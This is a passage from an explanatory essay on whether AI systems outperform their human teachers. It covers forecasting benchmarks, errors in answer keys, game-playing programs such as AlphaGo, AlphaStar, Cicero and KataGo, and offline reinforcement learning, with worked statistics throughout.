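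$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability of event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot named FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) said in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that it did better than experienced human forecasters and about as well as crowds of them. They tested it on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known. To keep those answers from the bot, they restricted the news articles it could read, as they explain in *AI forecasting bots incoming*. They also relied on the underlying model, GPT-4o, having no training data from after October 2023.

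Danny Halawi, a researcher who had worked on an earlier AI forecaster, then ran the team's code on 324 other questions that opened after November 2023. According to his results, included in the discussion of *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the human crowd's was 0.141 (lower is better). A claim of superhuman forecasting should hold up on new questions, and this one didn't. He also found that GPT-4o could name the person who became Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, the subject of one of the original test questions. The drop doesn't prove that leaked answers explain the first result, because the new questions may have been harder for the bot in some other way.

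FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticises several such claims and warns that information from after the event can leak into a forecast through the model or its sources. FutureSearch builds AI forecasters itself and discloses that interest. A later review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, also casts doubt on claims of parity with human forecasters that are based on already resolved questions. The safest remedy is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

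Metaculus does this in tournaments between AI bots and paid professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the following scores for a team of bots against a team of professionals. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
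| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest difference of 0.26 points is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that is not evidence that the teams are equally good. These figures imply a 95 percent margin of error of roughly six points in either direction. The bots have almost certainly closed most of the 2025 gap, but they could still be a few points behind or ahead. Individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. The bot team consisted of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 lost by 12 points.

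In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

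The human side of that comparison is thin. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, traces it to 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered other questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's own squared error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(p_i-o_i)^2-(m_i-o_i)^2\right],$$

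where $m_i$ is the market's probability on the day the forecast was due. The superforecasters score $0.0830-0.1003=-0.0173$ and Cassi's system −0.0220, so both did slightly better than the market. Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news arrives. Good Judgment sells their forecasts, but the objection is a fair one. The result concerns individual forecasts made once, and teams may well do better.

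The outcomes don't depend on human opinion, but many of the forecasts do, because the benchmark supplies each market question with the market's price from ten days before the due date. A system can therefore score well by repeating what human traders think. On a scale where always answering 50 percent scores 50, Dominus found that the benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters, who had also seen the price, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus had allowed for the number of entries tested.

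In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he called them close to top human performance, noting that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a current Metaculus competition. He works with an AI forecasting company, and he compares such results to exhibition matches. Overall, the evidence suggests that the best AI forecasters are about as good as the best individual humans on fairly short-term questions, but it doesn't yet show that they are better.

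### Answers that cannot all be right

Waiting until 2050 to check a forecast isn't practical. A chess game's result comes quickly, but it doesn't show which of the winner's judgments were mistaken. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes that a person could confirm without knowing the right answer.

Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 percent chance of getting through the group stage. Nobody knows the correct probabilities, but a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so at least one of the two must be wrong. In general, the method needs a rule about correct answers. If the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are related in a certain way, $P$, then their true answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ must be related in another way, $Q$:

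$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\Longrightarrow Q(y_1,\dots,y_n).$$

When $P$ holds for the inputs and the system's answers break $Q$, those answers can't all be the true ones.

The chess tests used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If there are no pawns on the board and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the position's true value, so the rating should stay the same. If the two ratings differ by $d$, at least one is wrong by $d/2$ or more.

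In 200,000 positions of this kind, Leela's ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in only 0.09 percent. Some of the rare failures were severe. In a position from a game between masters, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero. Increasing Leela's search eightfold reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A method designed to find failures found up to nine times more than random sampling did, so the number found depends partly on how testers look for them.

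Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict sporting records in successive years. The predictions sometimes moved in the wrong direction, even though a record time, such as that for the 100 metres, can only get faster. In another test, GPT-3.5 sometimes granted a suspect bail only after the researchers had added a crime to the suspect's record. This test assumes that a longer criminal record should never help a defendant. Few people would dispute that, but it isn't a law of logic, and if someone did dispute it, the test would depend on human judgment again.

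Passing these consistency checks proves very little, since a program that rated every chess position as a draw would pass them all and be useless. A system that fails them isn't necessarily worse than people. Leela fails some of them and still beats every human, and the psychologists Goldberg studied were inconsistent too. A contradiction proves an error and sometimes sets a minimum for its size, but researchers need some of the right answers to show that a system makes fewer errors than its teachers.

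### Settling only the disputed questions

They may need fewer than one would expect. Suppose people have written the answer key to a test of 1,000 questions, and a model gives the same answer as the key on 940. Let $m_i$ be the model's answer to question $i$, $k_i$ the key's answer and $t_i$ the true one. Square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The difference between the model's true accuracy and the key's is

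$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big([m_i=t_i]-[k_i=t_i]\big).$$

When the model's answer matches the key, both are right or both are wrong, so the two terms are equal and cancel. The comparison therefore depends only on the 60 questions where they differ.

An adjudicator can now judge those 60 again. The adjudicator shouldn't know which answer came from the model, and should have more time or better evidence than the people who wrote the key, such as a laboratory test or a patient's later history. If the model turns out to be right on 40 and the key on 20, the model leads by $(40-20)/1000$, or two percentage points. If neither were really better, the disputes would split like 60 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

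$$2\sum_{j=40}^{60}\binom{60}{j}\frac{1}{2^{60}}\approx0.013.$$

This two-sided sign test gives fairly strong evidence that the model is more accurate than the key, and it requires 60 careful judgments instead of 1,000.

The method measures only the difference in accuracy between the model and the key. Their scores are 98 and 96 percent only if all 940 shared answers are right. If 100 of them are wrong, the true scores are 88 and 86. The comparison is also with the key, not with the average person. For the system that copied the majority of three annotators with shared mistakes, the method would correctly show a tie with that majority, but not that both were worse than the average annotator. Comparing the model with individuals requires repeating the exercise with each person's own answers.

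The model and the key will both be wrong on some questions, and the adjudicator must be allowed to say so. Suppose that out of 60 disputed questions, the model is right on 30, the key on 12, and neither on 18. The model then leads by 1.8 points, and a sign test on the 42 questions with a winner gives a p-value of about 0.008. If the adjudicator has to choose one of the two answers and the key's mistakes sound more familiar, all 18 could go to the key, which would tie the score at 30 to 30.

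An adjudicator who shares the key's errors does more damage. In the earlier case, the model is right on 40 disputes and the key on 20. If 15 of the model's 40 correct answers contradict a mistake in a standard textbook, an adjudicator who learned from that textbook will side with the key on those 15. The count becomes 25 to 35, and the better model appears to be a point behind. Hiding the source of each answer doesn't help, because the adjudicator believes the wrong answer. The bias can instead favor the model under test if the adjudicator relies on an AI model that has learned the same mistakes.

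### Errors in real answer keys

Answer keys contain enough errors to matter. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, taking 100 from each of its 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5 percent of the test's questions contain an error, either a wrong answer in the key or a fault in the question, such as more than one correct option. In virology, 57 percent did. Errors on that scale could determine which ranks higher when leading models score within a point or two of each other or of a human score.

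Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists, has had worse problems with its answer key. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted 29 percent of the answers to its text-only chemistry and biology questions. For example, the listed answer for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, and chemists expect it to be a solid, not a gas. The exam's creators later estimated expert disagreement at about 18 percent for questions in biology, chemistry and health.

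The way they built the exam probably made such errors more common. To keep it difficult, they accepted only questions that leading AI models had failed. But when the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly also appears to fail. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 90 percent of the other 950. The filter keeps 95 of those and nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, so the filter alone raises the error rate from 5 percent to about 34 percent.

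A revision called HLE-Verified followed in 2026. Its reviewers approved fewer than 700 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised more than 1,100 and marked 689 as uncertain. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam. The reviewers used AI models to help check the questions, so a mistake common among models could have ended up in the new answer key.

A program marks every answer in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems from the organisation Epoch AI. That removes disputes over marking, but the program compares each answer with one worked out by the problem's author, who can make mistakes. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in twenty. Reviewers no stronger than the author may miss the same mistake, but requiring a formal proof of the author's answer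 would expose it.

These audits show that answer keys are often wrong, but not that the models are more accurate than the people who wrote the keys. To show that, an auditor would also have to count the cases where the model and the key disagree and the key is right. There may be many such cases on an exam made up of questions that models failed.

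## What have games shown, where the result settles who is better?

The rules of a game determine who won, so no answer key is needed. A program can win with a move that all its teachers would have called a mistake. Games have therefore produced the clearest cases of systems surpassing the people they learned from. But a win only shows who was better against those opponents and under those conditions, and several claims of superhuman play have weakened when the opponents or conditions changed.

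Elo ratings summarise many results in one number per player. A player rated $R_A$ should on average score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

against a player rated $R_B$, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points predicts a score of 76 percent, and a lead of 400 predicts 91. The formula assumes that a single number describes a player's strength against everybody, which is not true of some of the programs below.

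### AlphaGo, stage by stage

In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Fan won two of five faster, informal games.

To build the program, Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict human players' moves (*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). The moves came from 160,000 games played on an online server by people ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top of the server's scale. In positions outside its training data, the network predicted the player's move 57 percent of the time.

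A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. Training made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's moves less likely. After a day of training, the copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. The researchers next collected 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and trained a second network, called the value network, to predict the winner from the position.

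During a match, AlphaGo searched possible continuations, favoring moves that the human-trained network rated as likely and moves that had turned out well so far in the search. To evaluate a position, it averaged the value network's prediction with the result of a quick simulated game. The human-trained network guided this search better than the stronger self-play copy did, perhaps because people consider a wider range of promising moves. Self-play therefore contributed to the final program only through the value network.

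| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human-trained network alone | 1517 |
| The same network with search and simulated games | 2416 |
| The same, with the value network added | 2890 |
| The same program on many machines | 3140 |
| Fan Hui | 2908 |

The simulated games also used moves learned from people, so the second version contains no self-play. Search added about 900 rating points to the human-trained network, self-play about 470 and extra hardware 250. These gains depend on the order in which the parts are added. Replacing the human-trained network in the 2890 version with a much cruder move predictor lowered the rating to 2077, so good imitation still added about 800 points.

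Imitation alone probably left the network weaker than its teachers. The lowest-ranked teachers were 6 dan on the server. Two commercial programs that had reached that rank were rated 1929 and 1888 in the same tournament. By the rating formula, the network should score only about 10 percent against players of that strength. AlphaGo surpassed the people it had copied because it could also look ahead and learn from the results of games.

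### A move the experts doubted

In March 2016 a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals at the time would hardly ever have played in such a position. One commentator, a top-ranked professional, called the move very strange, and his co-host thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui needed some time to see its point, then called it beautiful. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply and later lost the game.

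David Silver, who led the project, said the human-trained network had estimated the chance of a person playing that move at about one in 10,000, so imitation can't explain it. Removing the teachers' random errors would have made the move even rarer, because that favours the moves they play most often. AlphaGo chose it because the search and the value network outweighed the prediction of what a person would do. A panel of professionals grading each move as it was played would probably have given this one a low grade.

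The win supports the move but doesn't prove it was the best one available, because AlphaGo might have won without it. A stronger test would be to have top programs play on from that position many times, with and without the move. Two games later, Lee won after a surprising move of his own, to which AlphaGo responded badly. AlphaGo could beat one of the world's best players in most games and still make serious mistakes in an unfamiliar position.

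### Go without human games

AlphaGo's success left open whether it had needed human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained a new program, AlphaGo Zero, starting from random play and giving it only the rules. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5185, compared with 3739 for the version that had defeated Lee.

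DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero through self-play, without human games, and trained another network of the same design on human games. The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. A test of agreement with experts would therefore have ranked the weaker player higher.

The strongest program to use human data, AlphaGo Master, had an Elo rating of 4858. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. If its chance of winning each game had been 95 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of winning all 60. Human games had been a useful starting point for Go programs, but AlphaGo Zero trained without them and beat Master by 89 games to 11.

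### AlphaStar and the meaning of a fair match

In the video game StarCraft II, players build bases and command armies in real time while seeing only part of what their opponent is doing. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained DeepMind's program AlphaStar to imitate players in the top 22 percent, using 971,000 recorded games. They then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players.

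The resulting imitators had an average rating of 3,699 on the game's own scale, higher than 84 percent of ranked players. But the teachers were all rated above 3,500, and those in the smaller set above 6,200, so most of the teachers were probably still better than the imitators.

The next stage was a league of programs that learned by playing one another. Ordinary self-play can go in circles, with a new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one, so the league kept old versions as opponents. It also included "exploiters", trained to find weaknesses in the main programs. After 44 days, the three main programs, one for each of the game's races, had ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8 percent of ranked players on the European server.

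Human data mattered much more in StarCraft than in Go. In a smaller experiment, reinforcement learning without human data reached an internal rating of 149, compared with 936 for imitation alone and 1540 for the two together. A beginner has to carry out thousands of steps correctly before a new strategy succeeds, and a program that explores at random is very unlikely to do so.

AlphaStar surpassed most of its teachers, but not the best of them. Its programs were on average within the top 0.15 percent of about 90,000 players, which leaves around 135 people rated higher. One was Dario Wünsch, a professional who worked with the team and had a rating of about 6,336. The headline of Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* therefore overstates the result.

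AlphaStar's most famous wins had come earlier, in December 2018, when a preliminary version won all ten games against two professionals, Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. Wünsch was not playing his usual race. DeepMind had limited how fast the program could act, and in the second game against Komincz it averaged 180 actions a minute to his 270. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that Komincz was fastest early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle, when each action mattered.

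In each of its wins against Komincz, AlphaStar sustained about 500 or more actions a minute in combat for at least five seconds. In the games between professionals that Korzekwa examined, nobody clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. AlphaStar could also see everything visible to its side at once, while a person has to move a camera around the map. A version with a camera limit lost to Komincz in January 2019. But it had trained for only half as long, and Komincz had found a weakness to exploit, so the loss doesn't show how much the wider view had helped.

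The later programs, whose ratings are given above, used a camera view and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. The maps were the same as those people played on, but the controls differed somewhat, although DeepMind (2019) described both "the same maps and conditions as human players". The programs received a list of units instead of an image, and they could target locations outside the camera view more accurately than people can. Wünsch found the later version very fair, though he had helped to design its limits.

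Canaan and colleagues (2019) argue that no game offers a fully fair comparison, because a program would have to be almost human in body and mind to face the same task. Requiring full fairness would rule out nearly every claim in this field. It is more useful to state the comparison's limits and say whether the claim is about decisions or overall results. For example, if a program wins by controlling its army faster than any person can, the win supports a claim about results but doesn't show better strategy.

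### Cicero and the value of talking

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, then all move at the same time. Agreements aren't binding, and players need allies to do well. Programs that learn only by playing against themselves can struggle in such a game. One earlier program was superhuman in two-player versions but did badly in games with several people, because it had learned habits that its human allies did not share.

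Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, kept their program, Cicero, close to human play. It learned to write messages from nearly 13 million that people had sent during games. A separate planning module predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and Cicero then based its messages on that plan. The planning module also learned from self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour.

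Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. Its average score was 25.8 percent, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4 percent. This comparison slightly overstates Cicero's lead, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100 percent and Cicero's gains lower its opponents' average. Cicero scored 1.8 times an even share, which would be 14.3 percent. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. These results fit the term "human-level" in the paper's title.

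The league showed that Cicero won, but not whether its negotiating had helped. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, organised 24 games in which two to four people, who knew that some opponents were machines, played against copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20. Its copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Chance would produce 20 or more wins only about 1 percent of the time.

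People were more persuasive than Cicero. When they suggested a move to another person, that person changed plans to follow it 21.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for Cicero's suggestions. The software that detected persuasion made some mistakes, but its error rates would have to differ greatly between people and Cicero to explain a gap that large.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 further games between copies of Cicero, varying what the copies could say. The best form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game) compared with sending random old messages, and the true effect could have been zero. Starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8. They conclude that Cicero wins mainly through strategy. The evidence is good but incomplete, because they never tested a silent Cicero against people, who might have ganged up on a player that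 didn't talk. The claim that Cicero mastered negotiation has not held up, though the claim that it plays Diplomacy very well has.

### What happens when an opponent looks for weaknesses

AlphaStar played on the European server under anonymous accounts, so its opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that their test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it. Other researchers did measure this for a Go program far stronger than any professional.

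The program, KataGo, learned by self-play and had no human teachers to surpass, so the attacks on it are evidence about claims of superhuman skill in general, not about learning from people.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. Most Go programs search as if the opponent chose moves the same way they do, but the attacker used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

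An early attack got KataGo to end the game too soon under an unusual scoring rule, and critics dismissed it as a technicality. A later attack did not depend on the rule. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds it. KataGo doesn't seem to detect the danger until it's too late, and loses the whole group.

The attacks won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo when it ran at settings strong enough to beat any human. The ring attack could still win when KataGo searched with up to ten million visits per move, a measure of how much it looks ahead. Yet the attacking program was weak enough to lose to human amateurs. A strong amateur on the team learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to beat several top programs convincingly.

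An amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every professional who plays normally. No set of Elo ratings can describe that. If $w(s,o)$ is the share of games that system $s$ wins against opponent $o$, its average-case and worst-case strength are

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}[w(s,o)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{o\in O}w(s,o).$$

Here $D$ describes how often the system faces each opponent, and $O$ is the set of all opponents it might face. KataGo's average win rate against people playing ordinary Go is close to 1, but the attack shows that its worst-case win rate is below 0.03 at the settings tested. Testing against a few opponents can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst result found. Even if no attack succeeds, a better one may exist.

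People have weaknesses too, and no professional has to face an opponent who has practised against a frozen copy of them. The attack therefore doesn't prove that KataGo's worst case is worse than a professional's in every sense. But a professional who lost a large group this way would probably be more careful next time, while KataGo remained vulnerable to the same attack until somebody retrained it.

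Retraining made KataGo harder to beat but did not solve the problem. KataGo's developer added positions from known attacks to its training, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the result. A new version of the ring attack won 56 percent of its games against the retrained program, which searched with 65,536 visits per move. That was a lower win rate than before. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. These defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat each of them.

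### One chess program, two ratings

The choice of opponent can change the verdict even when the opponent isn't hostile. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a chess program that Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained to choose moves without searching ahead. The training positions came from 10 million games between people, but the program's teacher was Stockfish, a chess program whose evaluations it learned to predict and which remained stronger than it.

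The program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but its rating against other programs there was about 2300. If two players' ratings differed by that much, about 600 points, the weaker player should score about 3 percent against the stronger.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the two pools of players may not be comparable, there may have been minor technical problems, and other programs may exploit this program's weaknesses in ways that people don't. For example, people often resign when they are clearly losing, but other programs play on, giving this one, which can't plan ahead, more chances to spoil a win. The program did earn its 2895 rating against people, but the rating is weak evidence of how well it plays chess in general.

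Later tests suggest that the lower figure was not due to chance. *CHSM8* (2026) tested several programs against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. The DeepMind programs and two others received ratings between 2230 and 2580. The same paper shows that ratings from a single opponent can mislead. A program called Otter rated 2021 against Stockfish, while two of the paper's own programs rated 1890 and 1903. By those ratings, Otter should have scored about two-thirds of the points against each of them, but it lost both matches. The ratings of the chess transformers trained on weaker players' games also came from Stockfish, so the same caution applies to them.

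Ratings from different pools can't simply be subtracted. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish a rating of 3652 from a list of computer programs, next to the 2895 from Lichess. The 757-point gap can't be used to predict how often Stockfish would win, because the two ratings are based on games against different sets of opponents.

### Superhuman compared with which human?

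In 57 old Atari video games, a program's score comes from the game itself, and there is usually no human opponent. Claims of superhuman play therefore depend on which human score the researchers choose for comparison. The usual measure is

$$100\times\frac{\text{program's score}-\text{random score}}{\text{human score}-\text{random score}}.$$

Scores are scaled so that a program that presses buttons at random gets 0 and the human baseline gets 100. The baseline came from a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. In 2020 a DeepMind program called Agent57 beat this baseline in all 57 Atari games.

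*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) had already questioned the baseline. On the same scale, the median world record was about 4,400, while the median for Rainbow, a leading program of the time, was about 200. A program could be twice as good as the tester by this measure and still be far below the best people. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) made the same objection to the claim about all 57 games and proposed world records as the standard.

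World records also have drawbacks as a baseline. Some took many hours of play, while researchers often stop a program after 30 minutes of game time, and a record is the best of many attempts by many people. A fairer comparison would give skilled players and programs the same time limit and use their average scores. The original result still supports the claim that these programs play better than someone with two hours of practice. But most of them learned from the game's score, not from human players, so the result is little evidence about surpassing teachers.

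### Which claims held

The claim for AlphaGo has held up best. The version that beat Lee had surpassed its teachers, and Master's 60 straight wins leave little doubt that a program that began with human games could beat the best professionals in ordinary play. Given the attacks on KataGo, "ordinary play" has to exclude games in which the opponent knows a trick for beating the program, but the attacks don't show that any professional would have beaten Master without one.

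The claim for AlphaStar holds for a stated percentage of players under stated controls, and the claim for Cicero holds for its game results but not its persuasion. The chess and Atari claims narrowed most because each depended on a particular human comparison. These corrections were possible because anyone with the program, or a record of its games, could change the opponent or the baseline and count the wins again, whereas a hospital can't replay a patient's treatment.

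## Do policies learned from recorded decisions beat the people who made them?

A policy learned from recorded decisions can do better than the people or programs that made those decisions. Most of the proof comes from simulators, where researchers can run the new policy and count its successes. In a hospital, they usually have only the old records, which include few patients whose doctors did what the new policy recommends. Some of the best evidence from outside simulators concerns bail, because courts assign similar defendants to judges who differ in strictness.

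Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed set of records, each listing states (such as a patient's test results), the actions somebody took and the rewards that followed. As *Learning from the Test* (2026) explains, the policy that produced the records can be anything from random exploration to expert demonstration. The algorithm looks for a policy that would earn more reward, without trying any action itself. The rewards can reveal that a rare choice worked better than the experts' most common one, which is all a majority vote among them can find.

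### Joining the good parts of two records

Suppose every route through a maze passes one junction, and two people have each walked through the maze once.

| Number of moves | Entrance to junction | Junction to exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First walker | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Second walker | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Learned policy | 3 | 2 | 5 |

An imitator that follows each walker half the time at both the entrance and the junction averages 12 moves. Copying only the better record doesn't help, because the two records are equally good.

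An offline algorithm can work backwards from the exit. Each move earns a reward of −1, and the algorithm estimates the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$Q(s,a)=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state. At the junction, the first walker's choice is worth −9 and the second walker's −2. The maximum keeps the −2. At the entrance, the first walker's route is therefore worth −5 and the second walker's −12. The learned policy follows the first walker to the junction and the second walker to the exit, a route that nobody has ever taken.

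Researchers call this stitching. It works only if both walkers are in the same situation at the junction. If the second walker picked up a key on the long way round, and the records don't mention keys, the new policy may lead to a locked door.

The maximum also causes trouble when it includes actions that nobody recorded. The algorithm has to guess their value, and the maximum tends to pick guesses that are too high. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how such errors can spread, since each estimate builds on the next one. Many algorithms therefore stay close to the recorded actions or lower their estimates for rare ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (2026) points out that staying close to the data conflicts with the aim of improving on it. Another method, implicit Q-learning, avoids judging unrecorded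 actions, and according to *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), it can still make good use of mediocre records.

### When rewards help more than copying

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that if a perfect expert supplied the data and the task has no special structure, no method, including offline reinforcement learning, can have a substantially better worst-case guarantee than behavioural cloning, which simply imitates the recorded actions. Both methods fail when they reach situations the expert never recorded.

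In theory, learning from rewards has an advantage over imitation when the data are noisy and the task is long. The bound on imitation's shortfall grows in proportion to the number of steps, $H$, while the bound for offline reinforcement learning grows only with $\sqrt{H}$, provided the records cover the situations that the best policy would encounter. Rewards also help when few moments are critical. For example, a robot crossing a wide room can take many directions, and the rewards show that most of them work, but it has little choice at a doorway.

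The experiments fit this theory fairly well. In the first three tasks below, a simulated robot arm manipulates objects, and a script supplied the demonstrations. In the other four, people demonstrated the task with a simulated hand. The figures are percentage scores.

| Task | Imitation, expert data | Offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
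| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Hammer (human data) | 71.0 | 78.1 | – |
| Door (human data) | 86.3 | 79.1 | – |
| Pen (human data) | 73.0 | 74.1 | – |
| Relocate (human data) | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The noisy data contained failed attempts and were no larger than the expert data. The failures helped because they showed what happens off the expert's path. With human data, the two methods performed about equally well. The largest gap was seven points, and the reported error ranges overlapped.

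None of these columns contains the teachers' own scores. An imitator that succeeds 14.5 percent of the time is probably a poor copy of the script, so a policy that beats the imitator may still be worse than the script. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends behavioural cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. Comparing against that baseline is a sensible test of an algorithm, but showing that a policy has surpassed the demonstrators also requires their scores.

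### What a simulator score means

Many offline studies use D4RL, a collection of datasets and simulated tasks that Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its normalised score, like the Atari scale, sets random actions at 0, but 100 is the score of a reference expert, often another program trained by reinforcement learning. A score of 100 may therefore be little evidence of how a policy compares with people. Suppose the records come from a half-trained program that scores 40, and the new policy scores 60. The new policy has surpassed its teacher but is still far below the expert. If the teacher had scored 5, beating it would have been easy and would mostly show how bad the teacher was. A paper should report the score of the behaviour policy, which produced the records, alongside the new policy's score.

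Tuning can also inflate a policy's measured advantage. Suppose researchers train 20 versions of a policy, each with a true success rate of 50 percent, and run each one 20 times in the simulator. The best-scoring version will succeed about 70 percent of the time by luck, so reporting that figure would exaggerate the result. The researchers will also have used 400 trial runs, which offline learning is supposed to avoid and a hospital could not allow.

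Tuning made a large difference in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues. Before tuning, their offline algorithm scored below imitation on 9 of 11 tasks with expert data. They tuned it without extra simulator runs but reported the best version of imitation from training, which gave imitation an advantage in the comparison. They also cite Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, who found that imitation is the better choice when researchers can do only a few test runs.

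In 2022, Gaoyue Zhou and colleagues collected more than 6,500 attempts at tabletop tasks with a real robot arm and found that offline reinforcement learning could use mixed data from related tasks and outperform imitation. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that learning from successes and failures more than doubled its robots' rate of work on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso. But those robots had also practised and received human corrections, so the gain did not come from previously recorded data alone. Both studies mainly compared training methods with one another, so they don't establish how the robots compared with the people who had operated them.

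### Working out what the demonstrators wanted

Many records contain no rewards. A video of someone playing a game badly may still reveal what they were trying to do, especially next to a video of someone playing worse. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. It takes demonstrations in order of quality and fits a reward function $\hat R$ that gives the better ones higher totals. For two demonstrations $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, the model is

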